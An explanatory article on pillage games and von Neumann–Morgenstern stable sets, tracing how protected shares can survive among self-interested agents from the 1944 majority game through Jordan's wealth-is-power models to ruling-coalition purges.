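# Stable allocations in pillage games, and whether a dominant coalition can be constrained

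## Coalitions, stable sets and the majority game of 1944

Pillage games are mathematical models of a society without law. Several agents hold a fixed stock of wealth, any group of agents may take wealth from any weaker group, and wealth makes its holders stronger. The economist J. S. Jordan published the general theory in 2006. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had introduced its central concept, the stable set, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that established game theory as a discipline. Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result also depends on what the others do. Pillage games belong to its cooperative branch, which deals with what groups can get by acting together.

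The models address an old political question, whether anything except superior force can stop a group that could take everything the others own. Law is the usual answer, but laws need an enforcer, and an enforcer strong enough to protect everybody's property is also strong enough to seize it. So the theorists remove the enforcer and work out what the remaining agents would do to one another. In 2025 and 2026, several authors asked much the same question about advanced AI systems and about small groups of people who command them.

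The simplest model in which restraint appears has only three agents, any two of whom can rob the third.

### Terms

An *allocation* divides a fixed total of wealth, set to 1, among the agents. With three agents, it is a list of nonnegative shares (x₁, x₂, x₃) that add up to 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called such a list an imputation. A *coalition* is a single agent or any group of agents acting together. The 1944 theory assigns to each coalition S a number v(S), the amount its members can secure by cooperating fully.

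Cooperative game theory assumes that players can make binding agreements, as Forgó (2004) states in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*. This is a strong assumption in a world without law, where nobody enforces agreements. But the three-agent game needs only a weak version of it, in which two agents stay together long enough to impose a division. After that, either may leave for a better partner.

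Allocation x *dominates* allocation y if there is a coalition S whose members all get strictly more at x than at y, and whose shares at x add up to no more than v(S). The first condition means that the members of S want the change, and the second means that they can impose it on those who lose.

The *core* is the set of allocations that no other allocation dominates. At a core allocation, no group has both the wish and the power to upset things. A *stable set* is a set V of allocations with two properties:

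- Internal stability: no allocation in V dominates another allocation in V.
- External stability: for every allocation outside V, some allocation in V dominates it.

Under this definition, an allocation outside V may dominate one inside V, but external stability guarantees that some member of V dominates the outside allocation in turn. No allocation dominates a core allocation, so every stable set must contain the entire core. Chander, an economist who has proposed a stable set for farsighted players, observes that the core has overshadowed the von Neumann–Morgenstern concept in the literature, although the core was introduced almost a decade later.

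A *decisive coalition* is stronger than all other agents together at every allocation. A *norm* is a shared expectation about what agents will respect, with no enforcer outside the group. The definition of a stable set does not involve expectations, so calling a stable set a norm is an interpretation of the mathematics and needs to be justified.

### Two against one

Three agents divide one unit, and any two of them can impose a division on the third. A coalition S has value v(S) = 1 if it has two or three members and v(S) = 0 if it has one. The same formal game can represent a vote or a fight.

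In this game, one allocation dominates another exactly when at least two of the three agents gain from the change. Any two agents can secure the whole total together, so they can impose a change that benefits them both. An agent acting alone can secure nothing and so cannot impose a change. All three cannot gain at once, because the total is fixed.

The core is empty. At any allocation, some agent holds an amount t > 0. The other two can take it and add t/2 to each of their own shares. Both gain, so the new allocation dominates the old one. Even equal shares are dominated, since any two agents can move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to 1/2 each. As Forgó explains, the core is empty in all the games of the class that von Neumann and Morgenstern mainly studied, where one side's gain is always the other side's loss, so they needed another idea of stability.

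Their best-known stable set for this game contains three allocations:

(1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2).

The set of these allocations is internally stable. In a move from any one of them to another, one agent keeps 1/2, one gains 1/2 and one loses 1/2, and the agent who gains cannot impose the change alone.

For external stability, take any allocation y outside the set. If two agents each held at least 1/2 at y, they would hold exactly 1/2 each, and y would be in the set. So at least two agents hold less than 1/2. The allocation in the set that gives those two agents 1/2 each makes both better off, so it dominates y.

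An example shows how an agent who abandons an allocation in the set can end up worse off. The agents have settled on (1/2, 1/2, 0), and agent 3, who has nothing, offers agent 2 the allocation (0, 3/4, 1/4). Both would gain, so this allocation dominates the settled one. But agent 1 now has nothing and can propose (1/2, 0, 1/2) to agent 3. This raises agent 1's share from 0 to 1/2 and agent 3's from 1/4 to 1/2, and it leaves agent 2, who gave up the first bargain for an extra 1/4, with nothing.

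Dominance in this example is also not transitive, which is why the theory is necessary. The allocation (1/2, 0, 1/2) dominates (0, 3/4, 1/4), which dominates (1/2, 1/2, 0), but the first does not dominate the last because only agent 3 prefers it. Dominance therefore does not rank allocations from worse to better, so one cannot simply look for the highest-ranked allocation.

In this stable set the winning pair takes everything, and the partners show restraint only towards each other, each accepting half. The game's other stable sets include a share for the weaker side.

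### A protected share

Pick one agent, say agent 3, and fix a number c that is at least 0 and below 1/2. Now take the set of all allocations in which agent 3 receives exactly c while agents 1 and 2 divide the remaining 1 − c in any way whatever:

(x₁, x₂, c), with x₁ + x₂ = 1 − c.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern called stable sets of this kind discriminatory, because they treat one agent differently from the other two.

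Internal stability holds because agent 3 has the same share everywhere in the set. If agent 1 gains from a change, agent 2 loses by the same amount, and one against one is a tie. (The tie matters: when wealth also counts as strength, the richer of the two wins it, and this whole family of stable sets disappears.)

For external stability, let y = (y₁, y₂, y₃) be any allocation outside the set, so y₃ ≠ c. There are two cases.

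Suppose first that y₃ > c, so agent 3 has more than the fixed share. Agents 1 and 2 can take the excess, y₃ − c, and split it evenly. Both gain, and the result lies in the set.

Suppose instead that y₃ < c. Agent 3 gains from any return to c and needs one ally. By symmetry, we can assume that agent 1 has no more than agent 2 at y. Together they hold at most 1, so agent 1 holds at most 1/2. The allocation (1 − c, 0, c) is in the set and gives agent 1 more than 1/2, because c < 1/2. Agents 1 and 3 both gain, so this allocation dominates y, which completes the proof.

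The second case also explains why c must be below 1/2. Suppose agents 1 and 2 hold 1/2 each and agent 3 holds nothing. To win one of them over, agent 3 must offer more than 1/2 and still keep c. This is impossible if c is 1/2 or more. A protected share must therefore leave enough of the total for its owner to win over an ally.

Agent 3 can do well or badly in a discriminatory stable set, depending on the fixed share c. If c = 0.4 and the other two agents divide the remainder evenly, agent 3 has the largest share. If c = 0, agent 3 gets nothing and agents 1 and 2 share everything. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that the game's only stable sets are the set of three allocations and the discriminatory sets, which form one family for each agent who might have the fixed share.

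### Why the two do not take it

Let c = 0.2 and suppose the agents start from an even division of the remainder. Agents 1 and 2 are a decisive coalition, so they could take the 0.2 immediately. The table shows what happens if they do.

| Stage | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accepted division | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Agents 1 and 2 take agent 3's share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent 3 wins over agent 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

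Each robber gains 0.1. Then agent 3, who now has nothing, offers one of them 0.8 in return for getting back its original 0.2. Agent 1 accepts, and agent 2 drops from 0.5 to nothing. Agent 3 could as well have approached agent 2, so neither robber can be sure of profiting.

An uneven division of the loot does not protect agents 1 and 2 either. If agent 1 takes 0.9 and leaves agent 2 with 0.1, agent 1 would refuse an offer of 0.8, but agent 2 would accept it. Agent 3 can always recruit whichever of them received less. The same mechanism limits agent 3 to 0.2. If agents 2 and 3 agree on (0, 0.6, 0.4), agents 1 and 2 can take the extra 0.2 from agent 3 and gain 0.1 each.

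So agent 3 keeps its property by force, which it can do because every pair in this game is decisive, including the pairs that contain agent 3. No coalition is both strong and closed to outsiders, since whoever robs agent 3 needs a partner whom agent 3 can recruit.

The table shows a weakness in this story. Agent 1, one of the robbers, starts with 0.4 and finishes with 0.8, even though the robbery is undone. An agent who expected this outcome would have good reason to start the robbery. The definition of a stable set requires only that some accepted allocation dominate the deviation, not that the deviators regret it. John Harsanyi later raised roughly this objection about foresight.

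### Standards of behaviour

Von Neumann and Morgenstern read a stable set as a "standard of behavior" that a society accepts. They did not claim that the mathematics alone makes agents 1 and 2 hold back. Once the players accept a set V, they regard the allocations in V as sound ways to divide the wealth and those outside it as unsound. In this account, a pair may see an unsound allocation that would give it more, but it is not tempted because it does not believe the division would last.

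They acknowledged that this is circular. An allocation in V is secure because the players treat the other members of V as live possibilities, and those are secure for the same reason. No single allocation in the majority game is stable by itself, since the core is empty; only the set as a whole is stable. They also saw that this circularity allows the same distribution of force to support several conflicting standards. The allocation (1/2, 1/2, 0) violates the standard with c = 0.2, and agent 3 will find an ally to reverse it. The standard with c = 0 permits the same allocation, although each agent is just as strong under either standard.

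Nisan (2021), in *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, makes the role of belief explicit. Everyone can see one allocation under consideration, and any dissatisfied coalition may replace it with an allocation that dominates it. When no coalition does so, the allocation takes effect. The players share a belief about which allocations are plausible final results, and this belief satisfies two rules. First, if y is plausible and dominates x, then x is not plausible, because a coalition would move from x to y. Second, if x is not plausible, then some plausible y dominates it, because a coalition will not bother to move to an allocation that it does not expect to last. The sets of plausible allocations that satisfy both rules are exactly the stable sets.

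In the table, the second stage is implausible because the third is plausible and dominates it. The first stage remains plausible even though the second dominates it, because nobody expects the second to last. This is close to a norm as defined earlier, a shared expectation with no enforcer outside the group. The equivalence follows almost directly from the definitions, so it is a way to interpret the stable set, not independent evidence that people behave this way. It also doesn't explain where the shared belief comes from, and Nisan presents the post as exploratory.

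The 1944 book illustrates a "standard of behaviour" with a market of one seller and two buyers. In the simplest version, the seller owns an object that is worthless to her and worth 1 to each buyer. A coalition can secure 1 if it contains the seller and at least one buyer, and nothing otherwise. If the buyers compete, they bid the price up to 1 and the seller gets everything; the core consists of the single allocation (1, 0, 0). But the buyers might collude to hold the price down and share the saving by an agreed rule. If they share it equally, the allocations (p, (1 − p)/2, (1 − p)/2), for all prices p from 0 to 1, form a stable set. When one buyer has less than an equal share, there is a slightly higher price at which that buyer and the seller both do better if the saving is split equally. Other sharing rules produce other stable sets, provided that neither buyer's part grows as the price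 rises. Von Neumann and Morgenstern left the choice of rule to the standards of the society.

### Which standard prevails

The most common complaint against the theory is that it does not predict which standard a society will have. Forgó reports that the existence of many stable sets did not trouble von Neumann and Morgenstern, who took each as a possible standard and left the choice among them outside the model. They also left open which allocation within the accepted set would result. Bargaining skill, outside forces or chance might decide it.

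In the majority game, every allocation belongs to some stable set. The smallest of the three shares is at most 1/3, which is below 1/2, so it can serve as the fixed share c of the agent who holds it. For example, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) belongs to the stable set that gives agent 3 exactly 0.01. The mathematician J. C. C. McKinsey wrote in 1952 of "an embarrassing richness of solutions" and reported doubts about whether knowing a game's solutions would help anyone play it more profitably.

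Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is defensible up to a point. Societies with similar distributions of power do have different customs, so a theory that derived a single custom from power alone would be wrong about them. The theory also has some content, because it restricts which outcomes agents can accept together, even where it permits each outcome individually. Agents who accept c = 0.2 for agent 3, for example, cannot also accept 0.3. The game proves that a protected share *can* persist among agents who care only for their own wealth, but it offers little reassurance about the weak, because it gives no reason to expect a share of 0.4 rather than 0.

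A second complaint is that a stable set may not exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that every three-person game of their standard type has one, and they hoped to prove it for all games. In 1968 William Lucas published a ten-player game that has none. Nisan describes it as a game of hot potato. Three regions of allocations dominate each other in a circle, and nothing outside them dominates any of them. In each region one of three players is stuck with a low payoff and can pass it to the next, while two bystanders gain a little with every pass. Declaring part of one region acceptable leads round the circle to a contradiction. When Forgó wrote, mathematicians had proved that a stable set always exists for four players, but the question was still open for five to nine. The known games without stable sets looked like rare cases that would have them if the numbers changed slightly. Still,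 a society could in principle have a distribution of force that supports no standard of this kind.

The theory is also static, so it does not explain how agents without a standard would arrive at one, or how they would move from one standard to another. A convention that protects agent 3 may be stable once it exists, yet agents may have no way to reach it.

### Norms that direct force, and norms that would do without it

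Whether norms can restrain the strong, as they seem to in the majority game, depends heavily on who is strong. A small change to the game shows this.

Suppose that agents 1 and 2 together can still impose any division, but agent 3's help is now worthless, so neither pair that includes agent 3 can impose anything. Whenever agent 3 holds a positive share, agents 1 and 2 can take it and split it, and both gain. Once agent 3 has nothing, no change can benefit both agents 1 and 2, and nobody else can force one. The core therefore consists of the allocations with x₃ = 0. Each allocation outside the core is dominated by one inside it, so the core is the only stable set, and the standards with c above 0 are no longer stable. If agent 1 alone can overpower the other two, the only stable set contains the single allocation (1, 0, 0).

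Agents 1 and 2 want the same things in both versions of the game and are equally able to rob agent 3. The only difference is that agent 3 can no longer turn one of them against the other. Agent 3's protected share in the original game therefore depended on two conditions. First, force was spread out so that any robber had to rely on a partner who could change sides, which allowed c to be anywhere from 0 up to just under 1/2. Second, the agents shared a convention about which amount in that range belonged to agent 3, so those with the force knew which division to restore.

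A norm of this sort coordinates dispersed force. It can help the weak a great deal, and it can differ between societies with the same distribution of strength. A norm that binds without any force would have to protect agent 3's share in the altered game, where agents 1 and 2 would gain by taking it and nobody could make them give it back. The theory of 1944 cannot produce such a norm, because dominance depends only on who gains and who has the power. To get one, a modeller has to change what the strong want, what they believe will follow, what they lose by taking, or which coalitions they can form.

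## Jordan's pillage games, 1999 to 2006: when wealth is also power

Two agents who rob the third in the majority game of 1944 are as strong after the robbery as before it. Outside the model, loot usually changes who is strong, because money pays for soldiers and land feeds them. Jordan built this effect into the theory and had a manuscript on the subject by 1999. In *Majority rule with dollar voting* (2003), he studied a society in which each agent's votes equal its wealth, and in *Pillage and property* (2006) he set out the general theory. He presents this theory as a model of Hobbesian anarchy, the lawless condition in which Thomas Hobbes thought people would live without a government.

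The change gives robbers a new reason to hesitate, because if the spoils make one partner much stronger, that partner can then rob the other.

### The model

Allocations are the same as in the theory of 1944, and together they form a set called a simplex. With three agents, the simplex is a triangle, and at each corner a different agent owns everything.

The new element is a *power function* π. For each coalition C and allocation x, π(C, x) is the strength of C when the agents own what x gives them. Jordan imposes three axioms:

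- Adding members to a coalition never makes it weaker.
- If no member of a coalition has less at y than at x, the coalition is at least as strong at y as at x.
- If every member has strictly more at y than at x, the coalition is strictly stronger at y.

If each member of C owns the same amount at x as at y, then no member has less at one than at the other, so C is equally strong at both. A coalition's strength therefore depends only on who its members are and what they own, not on how outsiders divide the rest.

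Kerber and Rowat (2011), in *A Ramsey Bound on Stable Sets in Jordan Pillage Games*, show that none of Jordan's three axioms follows from the other two. In one of their examples, every coalition has the same strength at every allocation, so nobody can take anything. They liken this case to strong property rights. Jordan's axioms exclude it because they require richer coalitions to be strictly stronger, so any security of property in his games has to come from the balance of strength.

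To find out whether allocation y *dominates* allocation x, let W be the set of agents who have more at y and L the set of agents who have less. Then y dominates x if

π(W, x) > π(L, x).

Each side's strength depends on what its members own at x, before any wealth changes hands. Agents whose shares stay the same take no part. Suppose a coalition's strength is its total wealth and the agents hold (0.4, 0.35, 0.25). Agent 1 can take everything from agent 2, because 0.4 exceeds 0.35. Agents 2 and 3 together could stop this, but agent 3 loses nothing and stands aside. Standing aside is shortsighted, because agent 1 now has 0.75 and can rob agent 3 next.

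### Why no coalition has a fixed worth

The theory of 1944 starts from a characteristic function, which assigns each coalition S a worth v(S). A characteristic function cannot describe a pillage game, because what a coalition can get depends on the current allocation and on whom it attacks. When strength equals wealth, for example, agent 1 alone can take everything at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so its worth would have to be 1. At (0, 1/2, 1/2), it can take nothing, so its worth would have to be 0. At (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), it can defeat either of the other agents alone but not both together, so what it can get depends on whom it attacks.

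Theorists had already extended characteristic functions to partition functions, in which a coalition's worth also depends on how the other agents are grouped. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, explain why partition functions do not help either. In both frameworks, a transfer of wealth makes the recipient better off but no stronger. The original theory of partition functions also assumed that all outsiders oppose a coalition, whereas in a pillage game only the agents who would lose wealth resist.

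### What makes a coalition strong

The results depend heavily on the power function, which is easiest to see in the core. An allocation is in the core exactly when every agent who owns anything is at least as strong as all the other agents combined. If an owner is weaker than the others combined, they can take that owner's wealth and divide it so that they all gain. If no owner is weaker, every robbery has a victim who can prevent it.

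Jordan concentrates on three power functions and uses a fourth as an example. Under *wealth is power*, a coalition's strength is its members' total wealth. *Strength in numbers* adds a fixed amount v for each member. The *Cobb–Douglas* function, named after an economic formula for production, multiplies the number of members by their total wealth, with each raised to an exponent. Under the *champion* function, a coalition is only as strong as its richest member. The table gives the results for three agents.

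| Power function | Strength of a coalition | Core | Stable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth is power | total wealth | one agent owns all, or two own 1/2 each | the core plus (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and its permutations |
| Strength in numbers, 0 < v ≤ 1 | total wealth + v per member | one agent owns all | none exists |
| Strength in numbers, v > 1 | total wealth + v per member | empty | (1/2, 1/2, 0) and its permutations |
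| Cobb–Douglas, 0 < α < 1 | (members)^α × (total wealth)^(1−α) | one agent owns all | none exists |
| Champion | wealth of the richest member | all equal splits among one, two or three agents | the same as the core |

The allocation (1/2, 1/2, 0) shows the effect of these differences. Agents 1 and 2 are evenly matched, and agent 3 has no wealth. When wealth is power, agent 3 adds nothing to either side, so the division is secure. But if head count matters at all, agent 3 makes its ally stronger than the other owner, and the division is no longer in the core.

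Under the champion function, the equal division (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is safe. Two agents who gang up on the third are no stronger than their victim, because their strengths are not added together. In the other games in the table, equal division is insecure because any two agents can ally to rob the third.

When v exceeds 1, a larger group beats a smaller one regardless of what each owns, and wealth only breaks ties. Jordan found a stable set for this game when the number of players is odd. Jordan and Obadia, in *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (2015), then proved that the stable set is unique for two or three players. They also found that exactly one stable set treats all players alike when their number is odd, the same one as in the classic majority game, and that no such set exists for even numbers from four upwards. For three players, this is the set of three allocations from 1944. The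 discriminatory sets are no longer stable because they relied on ties that wealth now breaks.

### Nine allocations

When wealth is power, every owner in a core allocation must hold at least half of the total, so either one agent owns everything or two agents own half each. With three agents, there are six such allocations.

The core is not a stable set by itself, because no core allocation dominates (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Agents can take wealth only from those weaker than themselves, and a tie leaves the allocation unchanged. Agent 1 cannot take everything, because agents 2 and 3 together match its 1/2, and they cannot take its half for the same reason. Agent 2 alone cannot take agent 3's quarter, because the two are equally strong.

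Take any allocation other than the six in the core and the three permutations of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and number the agents from richest to poorest.

- If agent 1 has more than 1/2, it is stronger than the other two together, so (1, 0, 0) dominates the allocation.
- If agent 1 has exactly 1/2, agent 2 has more than agent 3 and can take everything agent 3 owns. The result is (1/2, 1/2, 0).
- If all three have less than 1/2, agents 1 and 2 together have more than 1/2. They can rob agent 3 and bring themselves up to 1/2 each.

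In all three cases, the dominating allocations are in the core. Every stable set contains the core, so no stable set can contain an allocation that the core dominates. That leaves only the permutations of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). No core allocation dominates them, and they do not dominate one another, so a stable set must include all three. The nine allocations therefore form the only stable set.

### Why the third agent keeps a quarter

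At (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), agents 1 and 2 hold three quarters of the wealth and therefore three quarters of the strength. They could take agent 3's quarter and split it evenly, which gives (5/8, 3/8, 0). But agent 1 would then be stronger than agent 2 and could take everything. Agent 2 would go from 1/4 to nothing, so it should refuse to take part.

Splitting the loot differently would not protect agent 2. Agent 1 joins the robbery only if it gains, and any gain gives it more than 1/2, which makes it stronger than the other two agents together. Agent 2 would be safe at (1/2, 1/2, 0), but agent 1 gains nothing from that division, and agent 2 is not strong enough to impose it alone. If agent 1 were willing to help agent 2 without gaining anything, agent 3 would no longer be protected.

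Agent 1 can also rob agent 2, because its power of 1/2 exceeds agent 2's 1/4 while agent 3 keeps its quarter and stays out. The result is (3/4, 0, 1/4). Agent 1 then takes the last quarter too, so it ends up with everything and has no reason to regret the first robbery. Jordan's definition of dominance permits that first step, and the step does not violate the definition of a stable set, because (3/4, 0, 1/4) lies outside the set and (1, 0, 0) dominates it.

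Agent 3 could stop agent 1 by foreseeing that it is the next target and siding with agent 2, because their combined 1/2 is just enough to hold agent 1 off. Jordan covers this case by giving all agents a common expectation about where each allocation will lead. *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability* (Dutta and Vohra, 2016) describes this expectation as a function that assigns a final outcome to every state. Jordan proved that, with suitable expectations of this kind, the allocations agents would leave alone are exactly those in a stable set. He states this result in terms of a "farsighted core".

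Agent 1 would take agent 3's property at the first opportunity, and agent 2 declines to help only because it fears agent 1. The weaker agents deter the strongest because they understand that robbing one of them endangers the other.

An equal split would protect agent 3 less well. At (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), agents 1 and 2 can rob agent 3 and move to (1/2, 1/2, 0), where neither can rob the other because they are evenly matched. Agent 3's quarter is safe at the unequal allocation because any gain would let the largest owner overpower the other two.

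The size of the protected share also depends on how wealth turns into strength. Rowat and Kerber consider a version in which each agent contributes the square root of its wealth. The core stays the same, but (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) replaces (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Small fortunes now yield more strength for their size, so agents 2 and 3 can together match agent 1 with only 1/6 each. They end up with less even though their wealth is more effective, because they keep only what they need to balance agent 1.

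### Halves of halves

An allocation is *dyadic* if every share is 0 or one of the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Jordan proved that, for any number of agents, the dyadic allocations form the unique stable set when wealth is power. *Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung, 2008) restates this theorem. There are nine dyadic allocations with three agents and 35 with four, including equal quarters and (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8).

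Internal stability has a short proof. In a move from one dyadic allocation to another, an agent who gains must at least double its share, because the next dyadic number up is twice as large. So the gainers together take at least as much as they owned before. The losers must have owned at least that much, so they are at least as strong as the gainers and can resist.

To prove external stability, start from any allocation that is not dyadic and round every positive share up to the nearest dyadic number. The rounded shares add up to more than 1. Going down the list from the richest agent, give each agent its rounded share until the total reaches 1, and give everybody further down nothing. The total lands exactly on 1 because the amount remaining at each step is a whole multiple of the share just handed out, and the next share is no larger. Each gainer's wealth has less than doubled, so the gainers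 together took less than they already owned. The amount they took is everything the losers had, so the gainers were stronger, and the new dyadic allocation dominates the old one.

For example, (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) rounds up to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The first three rounded shares add up to 1, so the first three agents, with a combined wealth of 0.8, rob the fourth, who has 0.2.

The game in *Majority rule with dollar voting* has the same core but a larger stable set. In this game, a coalition needs more than half of all the wealth in society before it can take anything. The stable set includes every allocation in which one agent has exactly half, however the others divide the rest. So (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) is stable, because agent 2 cannot rob agent 3 with only 0.4 of the wealth. In the later game, agent 2 only needs more wealth than agent 3. Richer agents can therefore take from poorer ones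 within the remaining half too, which is why the stable shares keep halving.

By Jordan's finiteness theorem, a stable set contains only finitely many allocations under any power function that satisfies his axioms. Kerber and Rowat describe the idea behind the proof. Suppose a stable set contained a sequence of four allocations in which the same group W gained and the same group L lost at each step. W cannot be stronger than L at any of the first three allocations, or it would impose the next step. L cannot be stronger than W at any of the last three, or it would impose the step back. So the two groups must be equally strong at both middle allocations. But this is impossible, because every member of W becomes richer between those two allocations and every member of L becomes poorer. Such a sequence can therefore have at most three allocations, and since there are only finitely many ways to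 choose W and L, the whole set must be finite. Later work has put limits on its size. With two agents the maximum is three, which the wealth-is-power game reaches with (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1).

This affects whether a stable set counts as a norm. In the majority game of 1944, the size of the share a society protected was a matter of convention. The wealth-is-power game has only one stable set, so convention plays no part in selecting it. Which of the nine allocations a society of three ends up with can still depend on its history. The agents also need a shared expectation about what follows a robbery, so that part of the definition of a norm still applies. But relative strength determines what they expect, and a society could not decide to protect agent 3's share at 0.2.

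### One agent stronger than all the rest

Everything so far depends on ties, which a decisive agent never faces. Suppose agent 1 is stronger than all the other agents together at every allocation. Let t be the allocation that gives agent 1 everything, and let y be any other allocation. Only agent 1 gains in the move from y to t. The losers are some or all of the other agents, and by the axiom on added members they are no stronger than all the others together. Agent 1 is therefore stronger than the losers, so t dominates y.

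No allocation dominates t, because agent 1 would be the only loser in a move away from it and the others cannot overpower agent 1. So t belongs to every stable set. Since t also dominates every other allocation, {t} is the only stable set.

An example is strength in numbers with unequal personal strengths. Let each agent's strength be its wealth plus a fixed personal amount, 3 for agent 1 and 0.5 for each of the other two. Agent 1 has strength 3 even with no wealth, while the other two have at most 2 between them even when they own everything, so agent 1 takes it all. Foresight does not help the others, because they have no later move that could punish agent 1 or tempt an ally away from it.

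The result requires agent 1 to be stronger at every allocation. Mackenzie, Kerber and Rowat (2015), in *Pillage games with multiple stable sets*, construct a four-agent game in which one agent is stronger than the other three together at all but four allocations. At those four, the three weaker agents own everything and their combined power exactly equals the strong agent's. Two of the four belong to a stable set, along with the allocation in which the strong agent owns everything. In principle, then, a stable set may include an allocation that leaves nothing to an agent who can overpower the rest at almost every allocation. But Mackenzie and colleagues chose the exceptions to make a mathematical point, and the slightest change in wealth away from them would let the strong agent take everything.

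Unlike a decisive agent, a decisive coalition has the weakness that its members may fear one another, though this does not always help outsiders. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2019) studies power functions like the one above, with a fixed personal strength for each agent. Suppose this strength is 1 for agents 1 and 2 and 0 for agent 3. Agents 1 and 2 then form a decisive coalition, because their combined power is at least 2 and agent 3's is at most 1. They have reason to fear each other, because the richer can rob the poorer.

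Yet agent 3 loses its quarter. At (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), agent 2 has strength 1.25 and agent 3 has 0.25, so agent 2 can rob agent 3 without help. This leads to (1/2, 1/2, 0), where agents 1 and 2 are evenly matched. The allocations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2, 0) form the core and dominate every other allocation, so together they are the only stable set. When wealth alone was power, agent 2 could not rob agent 3 without making agent 1 stronger, which protected agent 3. Mutual fear among strong agents protects an outsider only if robbing the outsider would upset the balance between them.

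### Is pillage free, certain and harmless?

In Jordan's model, unlike most real plunder, a stronger coalition can rob a weaker one "costlessly and with certainty", and no wealth is lost in the process.

The usual defence is that people who know they would lose do not fight. Rowat and Kerber mention merchant ships that surrender to pirates, and voters who pay taxes to a government they opposed. Kerber and colleagues add a government that shelves a bill once it realises it would lose the vote. In such cases little is lost in the transfer because everybody can predict the result. Rowat and Kerber suggest that words like "pillage" and "jungle" may mislead, since they bring to mind clashes between strangers who do not know each other's strength.

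This defence works when one side is clearly stronger. It is much weaker for the allocations that make the theory interesting, which depend on exact ties. If (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) shifts to (0.51, 0.245, 0.245), agent 1 takes everything. If it shifts to (0.49, 0.255, 0.255), agents 1 and 2 can rob agent 3 and settle safely at 1/2 each. Agents would have to measure one another's strength perfectly to know that they were exactly at a tie. The table of power functions also shows this fragility, since giving each agent even a tiny, equal personal strength v leaves the three-agent game without any stable set. Jordan returned to the problem in *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009), which describes the balance of power as typically "too delicate" to support every efficient allocation once agents also produce wealth.

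The certainty that the stronger side wins matters even more than precision. Suppose two agents own x and 1 − x, and each wins a fight for the whole total with a probability equal to its share. The first agent's expected wealth after a fight is x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0 = x, which is what it already has. The same is true of the second, so any cost of fighting or any dislike of risk makes both prefer peace. Every division between the two is then secure, including (0.51, 0.49), which the pillage game turns into (1, 0). Jung cites a related result by the economist Stergios Skaperdas, who showed that cooperation can survive without property rights if the probability of winning does not respond too strongly to what each individual does.

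Such uncertainty does much less to deter a decisive agent. If the agent wins everything with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses everything, it will attack unless it already owns at least 95% of the total, so the others can keep at most 5%.

Costs have a similarly limited effect. A decisive agent who pays a fixed cost k for each robbery will leave alone anybody who owns less than k, which protects only people with little to take. This restraint involves no norm, since it disappears as soon as robbery becomes cheaper.

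The assumption that pillage destroys nothing matters less than one might expect. At (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), any gain lifts agent 1 above the combined wealth of the others, even if half the loot is lost in the robbery, so agent 2 has the same reason to refuse. A decisive agent still prefers damaged loot to none, so the attack would be pointless only if the victim could destroy nearly everything it owned before the robber arrived.

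Leeson and Nowrasteh (2010), in *Efficient Plunder*, argue that plunderers and victims can save a significant part of the wealth that plunder would otherwise destroy if they can make enforceable contracts with each other. That condition is hard to meet in a model of anarchy, where a victim who hands over their wealth in exchange for their life cannot hold the robber to the bargain.

Jordan also assumes that a coalition can use its force everywhere at once. Jung instead places the agents in separate regions and lets a coalition rob only people in the region where it has gathered. With three agents, the stable set then also includes divisions such as (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), if the two poorer agents live apart. Agent 1 is stronger than both together but can rob only one of them at a time. Robbing agent 2 would lead to (0.8, 0, 0.2), which is not in the stable set, so the original division counts as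 stable under the definition. Jung finds this implausible, because agent 1 would travel on and rob agent 3 as well. When he assumes that the agents can foresee this, the stable distributions of wealth are the same with or without distance.

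## Ruling coalitions and the fear of being purged next, from 2006

In the majority game of 1944, an agent who has lost everything can still recruit one of the robbers and win its share back. Losers in struggles for political power often have less chance to recover, because the winners kill, jail or exile them. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, modelled struggles in which a purged agent never returns. The winners in this model have a different reason to hold back, because once the losers are gone, the strongest winner can turn on the others. A weaker member of the winning group may therefore be helping to arrange its own removal by supporting a purge.

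The model also drops Jordan's link between wealth and strength. Each agent has a fixed amount of power, which the three economists picture as guns, and loot does not add to it. The balance of power shifts only when an agent leaves the game.

### How the model picks a ruling coalition

Each agent i has power γᵢ > 0, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' powers. A coalition is *winning* within a larger group if it holds more than a fraction α of that group's power, where 1/2 ≤ α < 1. The examples below use α = 1/2, a simple majority of power, unless otherwise noted. Since power never changes, any coalition with such a majority in the whole society is decisive.

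The ruling coalition divides the total wealth of 1 among its members in proportion to their power, and outsiders get nothing. Every agent therefore wants to belong to the coalition and wants its other members to have as little power as possible. Members cannot commit to a different division. Two rulers with powers 1 and 10 might want to agree on equal shares, but nothing would stop the stronger one from breaking the agreement.

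Let φ(X) be the coalition that ends up ruling when the members of X are the only agents left. Acemoglu and colleagues impose four axioms:

- Inclusion: φ(X) consists of members of X, so nobody returns from outside.
- Power: φ(X) is winning within X.
- Enforcement: φ(X) is self-enforcing, meaning that its members would all stay in power if they were the whole society.
- Group rationality: if several coalitions are both winning and self-enforcing, the one with the least total power rules.

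The last axiom is reasonable because any two winning coalitions have a member in common. Neither coalition can win without that member, who gets a larger share in the less powerful one.

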